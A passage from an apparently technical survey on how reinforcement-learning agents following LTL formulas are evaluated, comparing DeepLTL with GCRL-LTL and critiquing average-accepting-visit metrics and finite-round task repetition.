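Jackermeier and Abate's system, DeepLTL, learns to follow formulas it did not see in training. In each training episode, the agent gets a random finite list of things to reach and avoid, and the episode ends when it completes the list or breaks a rule. At test time, DeepLTL finds the cycles through accepting states in the new formula's automaton, chooses one, repeats it a fixed number of times to get a finite list, and follows that list.

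For recurrence tasks, they report the average number of accepting visits per episode, where each visit marks a completed round. For FG tasks, they report how many steps the agent stays in the target region after its jump. The table gives some of their results, averaged over 500 episodes for each of five training runs. GCRL-LTL is the only earlier method they knew of that could handle such tasks.

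| Environment | Task | GCRL-LTL | DeepLTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot among coloured zones | GF blue ∧ GF green | 3.14 rounds | 4.16 rounds |
| Robot among coloured zones | GF blue ∧ GF green ∧ GF yellow ∧ G ¬magenta | 1.31 rounds | 1.71 rounds |
| 7 × 7 grid of letters | GF a ∧ GF b ∧ GF c ∧ GF d ∧ G(¬e ∧ ¬f) | 1.49 rounds | 3.05 rounds |
| Plane with overlapping regions | GF(blue ∧ green) ∧ GF(red ∧ magenta) | 7.20 rounds | 12.12 rounds |
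| Robot among coloured zones | FG blue | 266 steps | 563 steps |

These numbers show that DeepLTL's agents complete more rounds than the baseline's in the same time, but they don't measure the probability of satisfying the objective. An average of four rounds can come from an agent that always completes four or from one that completes eight half the time and otherwise gets stuck at the start. A test that ranks policies by average rounds would prefer policy A, which takes the unreliable lift, to policy B.

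Rare breakdowns are even harder to detect. If each test allows four rounds, policy C averages 3.99, and only about two of 500 episodes contain a breakdown, although the policy is certain to fail eventually. Even 500 independent episodes without a breakdown would show only, with about 95% confidence, that the risk per episode is below 0.6%.

The FG result is also ambiguous because an agent that stays in the blue region for 563 steps may have left it then, or may have arrived late and still been there when the episode ended. The comparison also depends on when the count begins. DeepLTL's count starts when its policy chooses to jump, whereas Jackermeier and Abate start GCRL-LTL's count when its agent first enters the region, so a GCRL-LTL agent that passes through blue on the way to a stable position gets a low score.

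Later work still uses this measure. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) calls it standard, and *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) counts accepting cycles over exactly 1,000 steps. The benchmark suite *Jaxolotl* (2026) uses 512 episodes per formula and ten training runs. There, DeepLTL averages between 2.6 and 5.3 cycles on recurrence tasks, depending on the environment. One of these averages, 4.8, has a 95% interval of ±3.3, so retraining the same method can produce a policy that completes a very different number of cycles.

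On tasks that require reaching a region and staying there (FG tasks), DeepLTL averages 540 and 618 cycles in the same benchmark. *PlatoLTL* (2026) explains that after the jump in an FG task, every step without a violation counts as a visit, whereas in a GF task the agent has to travel between visits. The higher counts therefore don't mean that the agent is a hundred times better at FG tasks, and an average over both types would reflect almost only the FG tasks. *PlatoLTL* also reports that four of its formulas have an automaton that makes an accepting visit on its first transition, whatever the agent does, so an agent that stands still scores 1 on those tasks.

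*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) averages accepting visits only over runs that break no safety rule and reports the violation rate separately. Readers need both numbers because an agent that breaks a rule in 90% of runs still has an average of 20 if it makes 20 accepting visits in each of the other runs.

An evaluator could also report the share of episodes with at least, say, three rounds, the longest gap between rounds, and whether rounds become less frequent in tests ten times as long. A test can measure all three directly because they concern finite runs. The first would reveal the problem with policy A, since half its episodes contain no visit. Voloshin and colleagues suggest a similar relaxation for training, requiring the system to behave correctly for a long but finite time.

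### Repeating a finite task

A designer can also avoid the infinite trace by describing one round and having the robot repeat it. *Online Pareto-Optimal Decision-Making for Complex Tasks using Active Inference* (Amorese, Wakayama et al., 2024) does this for a robot arm that washes dishes. As soon as the robot satisfies the LTLf task F(wash ∧ F dry), the planner makes a new plan for the next pile of dishes, starting from wherever the robot is. Each round has a clear end, and an evaluator can count how many rounds succeed. If a round also has a deadline, the objective is finitary and so PAC-learnable.

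This works only if the robot always finishes in a state from which some plan can satisfy the task again, which Amorese and colleagues state as an assumption. Their planner has a model of which movements are possible, so an engineer can check the assumption against it. A learner whose episodes always reset to the same starting point gets no signal about whether it holds. Suppose one delivery route always succeeds but ends at the bottom of a staircase the robot can't climb. Another succeeds 99% of the time and ends back at the dock, but a failure leaves the robot stranded. The first route does better in single episodes. Without resets, the robot makes one delivery on the first route and an average of 99 on the second.

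The success rate per round also doesn't determine whether the robot satisfies the endless task. If every failure is permanent, a robot that succeeds in 99% of rounds has probability 0 of delivering forever. If it can try again after a failure, it delivers infinitely often with probability 1, even if it succeeds in only 1% of rounds.

Obligations that cross from one round to the next can also go unenforced. The cleaning clause is false for a round that ends with a spill waiting, even if the robot cleans it at the start of the next. If the designer exempts late spills and the next round starts with a fresh automaton, nothing requires the robot to clean them. The designer can carry the list of waiting spills into the next round, or return to a formula about the whole run, for example in Aminof and colleagues' LTLf+.
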